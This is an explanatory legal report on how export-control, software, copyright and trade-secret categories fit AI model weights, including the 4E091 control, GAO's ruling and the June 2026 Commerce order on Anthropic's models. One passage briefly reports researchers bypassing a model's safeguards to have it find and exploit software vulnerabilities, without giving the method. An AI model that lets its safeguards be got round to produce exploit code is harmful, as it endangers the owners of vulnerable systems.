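# How Legal Categories Built for Physical Objects Apply to AI Model Weights

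## What model weights are and why their legal category matters

Model weights are the numbers that a trained artificial intelligence model uses to turn an input into an output. A large model has billions of them, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model. How a court or agency classifies weights affects whether a government may restrict their export, whether a rival who copies them has stolen anything, and whether an injured user can sue over them. Legislators and judges developed the available categories for machinery, books, blueprints, computer programs and business secrets, all of which weights resemble only in part.

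### From training to a running model

A neural network consists of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and one more number, applies a simple function to the total, and passes the output to the next layer. For a unit with inputs x₁ and x₂, the total is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Training sets the w's and the b, which all count as weights.

A weights file contains little besides numbers. For example, in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) trained networks to play Atari games. Each network takes in the 128 bytes of the console's memory, passes them through two layers of 64 units, and picks one of 18 actions. It has (128 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 64 + 64) + (64 × 18 + 18) = 13,586 weights, and Kundu describes such a network as being, to its user, a list of numbers.

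The US Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export office, explains how model weights are produced in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Developers first design the architecture (the operations and their arrangement) and write it in computer code. At that stage the model's outputs are largely meaningless. During training, large quantities of data are fed through the model, and an optimisation algorithm, rather than a programmer, adjusts the individual weights to improve the outputs.

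Running a model requires its architecture, its weights, and inference code, which loads the weights and does the arithmetic on a user's input. The code is often public or easy to reconstruct, so the Bureau located the commercial value in the weights. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are AI models weights protected databases* (2024) similarly divides a model into a run file, which it calls "a classic piece of software", and a larger file of parameters, whose legal category is unclear.

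A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, occupies 140 gigabytes. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives a rule of thumb of two gigabytes per billion weights. Engineers can shrink the file by rounding the weights more coarsely. At half a byte per weight, according to Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?*, the same model takes up 35 gigabytes and fits on a single 80-gigabyte chip. Either version fits on an ordinary portable drive. Rounding changes practically every number in the file but leaves the model behaving much as before, so two files that hardly match can hold what any user would call the same model.

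### Holding the file and using the service

Most people who use AI models never have a copy of the weights. They have hosted access, which means they send a question over a network and the provider's servers run the model and return an answer. The provider can log the exchange, filter it, refuse it, or close the account. Someone who has the weights can run the model without anyone else's cooperation or knowledge. *Unlocking the Weights*, the law firm Cooley's advice to companies, explains that a company that runs a model itself keeps its data in house but becomes responsible for security, monitoring and safeguards, and may lose the indemnities that a hosted provider offers.

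An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The weights of a closed-weight model, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, stay with the developer or its chosen partners. Cooley warns that "open weight" does not mean "open source", since many open-weight licences restrict commercial use or redistribution in ways that standard open-source licences do not. *Unbundling AI Openness* separates the weights from the training data, the architecture and the records of performance, and a developer can publish some of these and withhold the rest. According to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, the digital ministers of the G7 countries rejected the two-way split between open and closed models in June 2026. The split is still useful for establishing who has the weights.

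Fine-tuning and distillation both build on an existing model but require different kinds of access to it. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's weights, so it requires either the weights themselves or a provider willing to do the work. Distillation trains one model on the answers of another and requires only hosted access, so a developer can lose much of the value of its weights even if it keeps them perfectly secure. Cooley notes that some licences forbid customers to use a model's outputs to train a competitor.

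### The properties that cause trouble

Copying weights is exact and costs almost nothing. The Bureau of Industry and Security observed that once weights are stolen, copies can be sent anywhere in the world instantly. The owner still has a working file, so the owner loses exclusivity but no object. Publishing weights is as hard to undo as theft. A carmaker can recall defective brakes, whereas the developer of a published model can post a corrected version, but every earlier download remains a complete working copy that its holder can copy again.

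People also can't make sense of a printout of weights. Someone examining a court exhibit or a customs officer inspecting a drive could not interpret even a modest network. AI models have recently begun to make some sense of small networks. Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 the raw weights of four Atari-playing networks, and it named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. It did much worse at identifying where weights had come from. When asked which language a text model had learned, it answered "English" in all 15 runs, although two of the three models had learned Python code and romanised Japanese.

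Yet the same file does things when a computer runs it, and small edits can change what it does. One of Kundu's networks always failed to drive a simulated car up a hill. After Claude edited the weights in a single reply, without retraining, the car succeeded in all 1,024 trials. Claude also raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 6.7% to between 51% and 58%, with edits that acted only at the model's output end. About a third of that gain came from a change in how randomly the model picked its words, so the gain overstates how much mathematics the edit taught it. Still, a recipient can turn a file into something that performs very differently, and it is unclear when the result stops being the original item. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that software licensing has fairly settled notions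 of modifying, merging and linking code, while a model can have a much broader range of derivatives.

### Five categories and three questions

Existing law has five main categories that could cover model weights: tangible goods, software, technology (export law's term for technical information), expression, and secret information. The choice of category determines which event triggers the law, who is responsible for it, and what a court or agency can order.

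| Category | Triggering event | Who answers | What a court or agency can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangible goods | Sale, shipment, or injury from a defect | Maker, seller or exporter | Damages, seizure, recall |
| Software | Export, or copying without permission | Exporter or copier | Export licensing, injunctions, destruction of copies |
| Technology | Sending it abroad, or revealing it to a foreign person | Whoever sends or reveals it | Export licensing, penalties |
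| Expression | Copying a protected work, or a government limit on speech | The copier, or the government | Damages and injunctions, or an end to the limit |
| Secret information | Taking, using or disclosing it improperly | The taker, and anyone who knowingly receives it | Injunctions, damages |

The row for expression is unusual because it contains two bodies of law that hold different parties to account. Copyright makes a private party answer for copying, while the First Amendment makes the government justify its actions.

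Real disputes have already depended on how people divide an AI product into parts. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as trained parameters plus architecture, and a system as the model plus an interface and other components. The same distinction separates duties under the EU's AI Act. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because components around the model had led it to generate the material. The distinction can affect remedies as well as liability. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the way OpenAI had gathered personal data for training. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures, but Sun and colleagues note that the data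 may by then have become embedded in the model itself, which the order did not cover.

### Whether weights are software at all

The case against treating weights as software rests mostly on definitions. In the US export rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security defines software as one or more programs fixed in a tangible medium, and a program as "a sequence of instructions" that a computer can execute or that someone can convert into executable form. Ordinary weights contain no sequence of instructions. They are numbers that the instructions in the inference code use in calculations. Some programmers draw the same conclusion. When a contributor to Fedora, a Linux distribution, asked in 2024 how to package pre-trained weights, one reply in *AI/ML Model and Pre-Trained Weight Packaging in Fedora* proposed treating them as "content", a class that includes images, audio files and "nonfunctional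 data sets".

That last phrase is awkward, because weights are about as functional as data can be. *Back to basics* (jzb, 2025) made this point in a debate over Debian, another Linux distribution. People use weights to get a task done, whereas audio files and PDFs are merely content. The same transcription program produces vastly different text depending on which model it loads, and someone could train a model to leave out certain words or to write code with security holes. jzb conceded that some fonts fall between content and functional data, and another participant linked to a font that is also an AI model.

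American copyright law has a looser definition than the export rules. The Copyright Act defines a computer program as a set of "statements or instructions" to be used "directly or indirectly" in a computer to produce a certain result. The word "indirectly" leaves some room for weights. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats weights as instructions to a machine, comparable to object code, the form of a program that processors execute. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, reject the comparison because programmers write source code by hand and a compiler translates it into object code, whereas training determines the weights. Their objection concerns authorship, so it matters a great deal to whether anyone owns a copyright in weights, but much less to whether weights direct a machine.

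Recent experiments complicate the claim that weights contain no instructions. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra write the weights of a network for the game Breakout directly, without training. In the network they examined most closely, only 815 of the 20,486 weights were nonzero. Two AI models separately translated that network into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, so it is hard to say that the file holds no program. But the result does not extend to the weights that matter commercially. When the task was to recognise handwritten digits, for which nobody can write down neat rules, Astra's networks averaged 50% accuracy, against 97% for a trained one. Goworek and colleagues write that the functions of individual components in normally trained networks are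 almost impossible to disentangle.

A file of weights may or may not contain a program, and its format is not enough to tell which. Under the wording of the export rules, there is a stronger argument for calling ordinary trained weights data. If a rule is meant to control what a product does, the argument for calling them software is stronger, because a developer can change the product's whole behaviour by swapping the weights, without changing any code. Everyone would recognise weights and inference code packaged together as software, but people publish, license and steal weights separately. The Bureau did not settle the matter. Its 2025 rule describes AI models as "software programs" but lists the weights under classification 4E091, where the E stands for technology.

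### Intangible things and triggering events

Several legal categories already cover intangibles, so the intangibility of weights does not fully explain these difficulties. Under the export rules, technology may take "any tangible or intangible form", and the Bureau's examples include formulae, tables and spoken communications. A transfer can be a transmission as well as a shipment. Trade secret law protects information whether or not anyone has written it down.

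Even a rule that requires a physical object may present little difficulty. Copyright law defines copies as material objects, and *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) argues that weights qualify because they are static files on physical media, which stay the same between uses unless someone retrains the model. But *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) finds the statutory text too incoherent to settle whether weights are a copy of anything. It doubts whether a book is fixed in the numbers, though nobody disputes that the disk storing them is a physical object.

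The mismatch is more often in the event that triggers a law. A user abroad can benefit from a hosted model's weights without the weights crossing a border. A competitor can distil a model by copying its answers, without copying the weights file. When a developer publishes weights, any number of strangers can download them from a single upload, so officials have no individual sale or shipment to examine.

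A legislature can define the events a statute covers. California did this in its 2025 law on the most powerful models, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it lets outsiders use, change or copy it, or combine it with other programs, which covers both hosted services and downloads. Its duties fall on whoever trained the model, or began to, using more than a set amount of computing power. Theft of the weights must be reported if it results in death or bodily injury.

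In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security instead based its rule on the physical location of the weights. It required no licence for open-weight models and placed no new restrictions on applications and programming interfaces. A company could therefore need a licence to copy a controlled model onto a server abroad, but faced no new requirement if it used the same model on a server in the United States to answer foreign customers' questions.

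## Weights as an item under export controls

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exporting goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. They divide items into software (programs), technology (information needed to develop, produce, use or repair an item, such as a blueprint or a manual) and commodities (everything else, from chips to chemicals). The most sensitive items appear on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN).

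The first digit of an ECCN gives the field, such as 3 for electronics or 4 for computers. The letter gives the type of item, with A for finished equipment, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology. Three more digits identify the entry. ECCN 4A090 covers computers that contain certain advanced chips, and 4D090 covers software for those computers. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security added 4E091 for the weights of certain AI models, in a rule usually called the AI Diffusion Rule.

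### Why the letter E matters

Most E entries depend on an A or D entry. ECCN 4E001, for example, covers technology for developing or producing computers and software described in other category 4 entries. ECCN 4E091 does not depend on another entry in this way. No entry controls the model as a whole, its architecture or its inference code. The Bureau reasoned that a hostile government that had only the code could not use the model, and could not train its own weights without thousands of advanced chips.

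The letter also affects what a company may do inside the United States. Under the EAR, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a deemed export, treated as an export to that person's country, but releasing object code is not. If the Bureau had classified weights under D, a laboratory could have argued that they resemble object code, since people don't write them by hand and can't read them, and that it could therefore give a foreign engineer in San Francisco a copy without a licence. The laboratory can't make that argument when weights are classified under E, as technology.

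The Bureau applied the licence requirement to deemed exports but exempted most of those that matter to large laboratories. The requirement did not apply to permanent regular employees of companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in the United States or 18 partner destinations such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of an American laboratory could therefore work with controlled weights without a licence. The exemption did not cover a foreign researcher on a short visit, or a foreign engineer in the California office of an Indian company. The Bureau's introduction to the rule describes the exemption as covering anyone these companies employ, but the regulation's narrower wording is legally binding.

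### Counting training operations

ECCN 4E091 covers the "parameters" of an AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more "operations". Parameters are any values the model learned during training, including weights and biases. Operations are the mathematical steps of the initial training and all later training, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and curating the data.

The Bureau's technical notes explain how to count training operations. A network layer with I inputs, O outputs and no biases has N = I × O weights. Running one piece of training data forward through the layer takes N multiplications and N additions, or 2N operations. Running the error backward to work out how to adjust the weights takes another 4N. Each piece of data therefore takes 6N operations, and D pieces take 6ND. For a language model, N is roughly the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that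 make up the training text.

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above it. The model reaches the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens. The formula assumes that every token passes through every weight. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only a small share of the weights, and only that share counts towards the parameter count in the formula, so a model with the same file size can be far below the threshold.

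| Model | File size at two bytes per weight | Training operations | Meets the 4E091 threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 2 terabytes | 9 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 1 trillion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 2 terabytes | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion used per token, 20 trillion tokens | 2 terabytes | 6 × 10²⁴ | No |

Nobody could classify the first two files by inspecting them, because the legal status of a weights file depends on how it was made, and the evidence for that is in the developer's training records. By contrast, the neighbouring entries define controlled chips by their processing performance, which a laboratory can measure.

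The Bureau chose the number of operations used in training as a "reasonable proxy" for what a model can do. Researchers had found that, for a given architecture, models trained with more computing power tend to perform better. Developers also decide how much computing power to use before training starts, so they know in advance whether a model will meet the threshold. The Bureau set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because weights below that level were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers. It accepted that better measures of capability might be developed.

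If only a model's own training operations counted, a developer could train a large model, keep it in the country, and use its outputs to train a small one that stays under 10²⁶. To prevent this, the technical notes also count the operations spent generating training data if more than a tenth of a model's training operations use unpublished data generated by a single other model. In that case, if the other model's weights are also unpublished, the operations spent training it count too. For example, a small model trained with 10²⁴ operations, mostly on the outputs of a closed model that took 1.5 × 10²⁶, counts as having more than 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the larger model's weights had been published, the small model would have stayed well below the threshold.

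### Licences, foreign models and storage abroad

An exporter needed a licence to send 4E091 weights anywhere in the world. Applications for recipients headquartered outside the United States and the 18 partner destinations faced a presumption of denial. The Bureau explained that a single diversion could permanently give a recipient such as a terrorist group the model's full capabilities.

The rule also covered weights that had never been in the United States. If a 4E091 model was trained in a foreign data centre on chips or servers subject to American export rules, its weights were subject to those rules too. The Bureau did this by extending a doctrine written for factories, treating the data centre as a plant, the chips as major components of the plant, and the weights as the plant's product. The weights remained subject to the rules even after being fine-tuned or rounded to lower precision.

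Companies based in the partner destinations could use an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization instead of applying for a licence. It allowed them to hold the weights in any country except Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, if the storage facility met a list of security conditions.

Several of the conditions could protect any valuable object. The facility needed a windowless server core and either a roving guard patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. An outside assessor had to certify its computer security every year. The operator had to vet staff, turn away anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services, and run a programme to detect insiders who might steal the weights.

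Other conditions were specific to weights. The operator had to store them on dedicated devices that held no other organisation's data, and to limit how fast information could leave through every interface to the weights. An interface fast enough for someone to extract the weights within six months could offer only a narrow, well-defined service, such as answering users' questions. Extracting a two-terabyte file in six months requires about 127 kilobytes a second, which is slower than most home internet connections. These conditions suit weights better than anything else in the rule, because they are designed for a thief who copies the file and leaves the original in place.

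The Bureau also worried that a cloud provider in the United States might train a model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company and hand over the weights, which the subsidiary could quickly send to its parent. It listed this arrangement as a warning sign when the parent was based outside the partner destinations. It told providers to ask whether the customer planned to export the model, because a provider that ignored the risk might be aiding a violation.

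### The exclusion for published weights

None of these controls applied to published weights. The EAR do not apply to most technology and software that has been made available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination, for example by being posted on an open website, and a note to 4E091 confirmed that this held for weights. An American developer that wanted to send the weights of a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to one company in Brazil needed a licence and would probably have failed to get one. The developer could, however, post the same file for anyone to download, including that company and everyone in China, without a licence.

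The Bureau used "open-weight" and "published" as if they meant the same thing, but the EAR's definition of "published" may not cover all open-weight models. Many open-weight licences restrict redistribution, as Cooley pointed out, and a developer that forbids users to pass the weights on has arguably not published them under that definition.

Publishing one model's weights could also remove controls on other models. A second note to 4E091 excluded any model trained with fewer operations than a threshold, defined as the number needed to match the best open-weight model on a range of common benchmarks using the most efficient published training methods. If the threshold was 3 × 10²⁶ operations, 4E091 did not cover a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶. Once the threshold had risen, better training methods could not lower it. The Bureau argued that nobody would bother to steal a weaker model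 when a stronger one was available for free. Exporters could rely on official guidance about the current threshold or ask the Bureau to classify a particular model.

The Bureau described this as an exclusion for closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, but the note compares training operations rather than capabilities. The Bureau itself observed that closed developers have secret methods that get more capability out of the same computing power. A closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations could therefore outperform the open model and still qualify for the exclusion.

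Developers who built on open-weight models received an allowance too. They could train a published model further, keep the new weights secret, and remain outside 4E091 as long as the additional training stayed within 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the benchmark figure from the second note, whichever was higher. With a benchmark figure of 3 × 10²⁶, the allowance was 7.5 × 10²⁵. (The introduction to the rule gives the fixed amount as 2 × 10²⁵, but the regulation itself has 2.5 × 10²⁵.)

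The Bureau gave several reasons for not controlling published weights. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones. Open weights let small research groups study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and let small companies build products that the large developers lack the expertise to make, such as translation tools. Governments and independent researchers can also examine the models for risks. The Bureau concluded that these benefits outweighed the dangers "for now" and promised to continue monitoring.

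These are good reasons for not controlling the open models of January 2025, but poor reasons for an exclusion with no upper limit. The note would also have applied to a published model trained with 10²⁷ operations, however dangerous, and the weights would already have been public by the time the Bureau could amend the rule. The Bureau presumed that licence applications should be denied because a single leak could be permanent, yet publication makes the weights available to everyone at once. The exclusion also gave each developer some power over the controls on its rivals. A Chinese company that published a strong enough model would have lifted the American licence requirement for every less powerful closed model.

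The Bureau could have written a narrower exclusion, because the EAR already make exceptions to the general rule on publication. Certain files for 3D-printing firearms remain controlled even after someone posts them online. So does some encryption software, which the Bureau says it controls "because of its functional capacity" and not for any information it conveys. Weights could easily be described in the same way. A separate and harder question is whether the First Amendment would let the government require a licence before a developer publishes them.

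### Whether the rule is in force

Companies were to begin complying with most of the Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. Many people took this for a repeal, and the law firm Akin Gump titled its note to clients *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The department's own wording was inconsistent. It wrote in the web version of its press release that it had "announced" a rescission, and in the PDF that it had "initiated" one.

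Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which advises Congress on whether agencies follow the law, to review the matter. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision dated 12 May, separated two things that the press release had combined. The first was the planned rescission. The department told GAO that it had only begun the process and that the rule would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until the process was complete. GAO agreed that the rule was still law, a year after its supposed repeal.

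The second was the decision not to enforce the rule in the meantime. The department argued that this fell within its internal enforcement discretion. GAO disagreed, because the instruction was final, applied to every exporter, and in practice removed the duty to obtain licences. It contrasted the case with a 12-month grace period for student loans, during which borrowers still owed their payments and interest continued to build up. The department had also written that its policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", which suggested that its effects were not only internal. GAO concluded that the policy was itself a rule, and that under the Congressional Review Act it could not take effect until the department submitted it to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO. The law firm Pillsbury reported that the Bureau had not done so.

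The decision had little immediate effect. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, noted that GAO cannot make the Bureau enforce anything. Exporters still faced some legal risk. Pillsbury pointed out that the government has five years to pursue export violations, so a later administration could in principle act against shipments made during the pause, though companies would have a fair argument that they had relied on the announcement.

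The formal repeal took much longer. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), the Bureau sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. The Bureau had said the rule would rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule. An interim final rule on advanced chips took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it restored the earlier country-based licence requirements for chips and added five more countries, with an exclusion for companies based in the United States. Gayed's investor newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), reports a formal repeal of the Diffusion Rule and the same five-country exclusion, so it appears to describe the same measure.

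The reports of a rescission in 2025 were therefore wrong, but the report of a repeal in November 2026 is probably right. It is less clear whether the control on weights, ECCN 4E091, survives. The Diffusion Rule created it, so it is gone if the Bureau repealed the whole rule. But the earlier plan was for a partial repeal, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), mentions chips and servers but not weights. Without 4E091, unpublished weights would generally fall into the residual class EAR99, which needs a licence mainly for embargoed countries and for forbidden users and uses. The difference has been small in practice so far, because the non-enforcement policy began before anyone had to comply with 4E091.

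### Weights trained on exported chips

The Bureau can also control weights by attaching conditions to the chips that produce them. The Diffusion Rule did this for data centres that sought approved status to receive large numbers of chips. They could store 4E091 weights only in the partner destinations or in secure facilities elsewhere run by companies based in those destinations. Those facilities could not be in Macau or the embargoed countries.

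A January 2026 rule also sets conditions on licences to sell certain advanced chips to China. According to the Federal Register (2026), the seller may ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before export. The applicant must list remote users who are located, or have a parent company, in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule also limits transfers of weights trained on the exported chips.

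A condition of this kind avoids most of the difficulties with 4E091. The Bureau does not have to decide whether weights are technology or software, because the limit is attached to the chips. Checking compliance is harder. The laboratory can confirm what a chip does before it ships, but the weights do not exist then, so the Bureau must later rely on the buyer's account of what it trained and who received a copy. If a copy reaches someone who never agreed to the conditions, the Bureau must again decide whether the weights are themselves a controlled item.

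## Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

The controls described so far apply to copies of model weights, but most users of closed-weight models have only hosted access and never receive a copy. Until 2026 the US government did not treat hosted access as an export, even when the user was abroad. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department took the opposite position in a letter to Anthropic. It withdrew the resulting restrictions 18 days later without settling whether hosted access is legally an export.

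### The June 2026 order

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Legally, this was a licence requirement. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models to any foreign person. That term covers foreign companies and nearly everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident.

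Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models worldwide. The UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models, lost access along with the paying customers.

The department had acted after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, used the model to find software vulnerabilities, and had it write code showing how to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

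Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, and *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes its main terms. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees, or its own foreign employees, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick wrote that the exemption included "deemed exports", so the department evidently believed that a foreign employee in California who used the model was receiving an export.

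Lutnick withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. It had also trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for reinstating it and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

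### The two provisions the department cited

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security sends privately to tell a company that it needs a licence for a specific activity. The Bureau can do this without first publishing a rule or inviting comments. The Commerce Department had fairly regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes, but it had not previously issued one covering every foreigner in the world.

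One provision Lutnick cited, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows the department to place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. A model that can find unknown flaws in software is plausibly such a technology, and the provision does not limit the controls to particular countries.

The procedural difficulty is that section 4817, as Congress wrote it in 2018, applies to technologies that an interagency process has identified. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had gone through no interagency review. He explained that "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). That may be right about letters in general, but it does not establish that anyone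 had identified these models, or models like them, in the way section 4817 requires.

Lutnick also cited 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, which lets the Bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the Bureau a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. The department could add that a control limited to the named countries would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from Toronto as easily as from Beijing.

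That argument might justify checks on suspicious accounts in other countries, but it is a weak basis for a licence requirement covering every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Mayer Brown calls that requirement "without precedent". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

Section 4817 is therefore the better of the two provisions for an order this broad. But both authorise controls on exports, re-exports and transfers, and neither defines using a hosted model as any of these. If it is none of them, neither provision authorises the order, however dangerous the models were.

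### From a prompt to a release

Suppose a Canadian programmer asks Fable 5 to check some code. The prompt travels over the internet to a server, which runs the model and sends back an answer. The programmer never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.

If a programmer uses Anthropic's hosted model from Toronto, the Commerce Department has to show that Anthropic sent or took the model out of the United States, but only the model's answer crossed the border. If the programmer is in San Francisco, nothing crossed the border, and the department has to rely on the deemed-export rule, which requires a release of technology or source code.

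In a 2016 rule quoted in the Harvard Law Review, the Bureau explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that "potential access" to technology is not one either, because it does not reveal the technology. Under this reading, an engineer with the password to a folder of controlled blueprints has not received them until opening it. A Fable user has even less access than that engineer, because no prompt can open the weights file.

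Harvard Law Review also draws on the exclusion of object code from the deemed-export rule, which applies even though a determined recipient could work backwards from object code to something like the source code. If the possibility of such laborious extraction does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of extracting a model's abilities through its answers should not make hosted access one. The comparison is less helpful for the programmer in Toronto than for the one in San Francisco, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. Even so, the Toronto programmer receives only an answer, not the whole program that a recipient of object code would have.

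The Bureau had also considered cloud services directly, in advisory opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014. The law firm Wiley summarises its position in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In 2009 the Bureau concluded that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the EAR, and in 2014 it reaffirmed this. Over several opinions it also took the view that a company does not export software by hosting it on an American server for foreign users, provided that they:

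- cannot download the software;
- receive no code and no software licence key;
- receive no controlled technology.

Fable 5 easily meets the conditions on downloading and code. A customer's access key doesn't change this, because it opens an account on Anthropic's server rather than unlocking a program in the customer's possession. Whether Fable 5 meets the condition on controlled technology is less certain, since a model can write things that ordinary hosted software cannot, and some of its answers might be controlled.

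Advisory opinions do not bind a court, and an agency can change its interpretation. But companies across the industry had relied on these opinions for years, and Mayer Brown found them still posted on the Bureau's website at the end of June 2026.

The department's view that access is a release creates a further problem. Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the exclusion for published software and technology. On the usual view that argument would be far-fetched, since Anthropic had kept the weights secret. But Anthropic had offered Fable 5 to the general public, and if answering a user's questions releases the model to that user, offering to answer anyone's questions looks much like publishing it. The department could reply that Anthropic's terms of use restricted what customers did with the service, but it would still be arguing that the same conduct discloses the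 model under one rule and leaves it unpublished under another.

### Weights, outputs and all access

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things the government might have been trying to control: the weights, particular dangerous outputs, and any use of the model. The legal case is different for each.

| What the government controls | What the foreign person receives | Whose access needs a licence | Main difficulty |
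|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The file or its contents | Foreign staff who work with the weights, and recipients of copies abroad | Does not affect ordinary users |
| Dangerous outputs | An answer that is itself controlled technology | Foreign users who obtain such answers | Someone must tell these answers from harmless ones |
| All access | Any answer | Every foreign user | The Bureau has not treated hosted use as an export |

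Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export controls, because they are the technology itself. A control on them would have applied mainly to Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warns that it could have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. ECCN 4E091, which was not being enforced at the time, also did not cover hosted use.

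The argument about outputs has some promise for the government. The EAR cover some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Mythos 5 wrote instructions for building a controlled hacking tool, those instructions might be controlled technology, just as a blueprint might be. Anthropic would plainly have released them to the user, so the department would not need to prove that the user had received the model.

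This argument doesn't fit the order Lutnick issued. He imposed the licence requirement on the two models by name, without mentioning individual outputs or identifying any controlled item that the outputs would help someone build. Most of Fable's answers could not have qualified anyway. A lawyer in Montreal who asks for a draft lease, for example, receives no technology in the export-control sense. To justify banning that lawyer, the department would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably separate the lease from the hacking tool, so only a complete ban was safe. Rozenshtein thinks the blanket order depends on this point, a question of fact on which the two sides disagreed.

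Distillation gives the department an argument for controlling all access. If enough answers can reproduce most of what makes a model valuable, it seems artificial to treat the answers as harmless and the weights as a strategic asset. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that Chinese laboratories distil its models. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. The report had a single source, and Anthropic denied that anyone had raised the issue with it.

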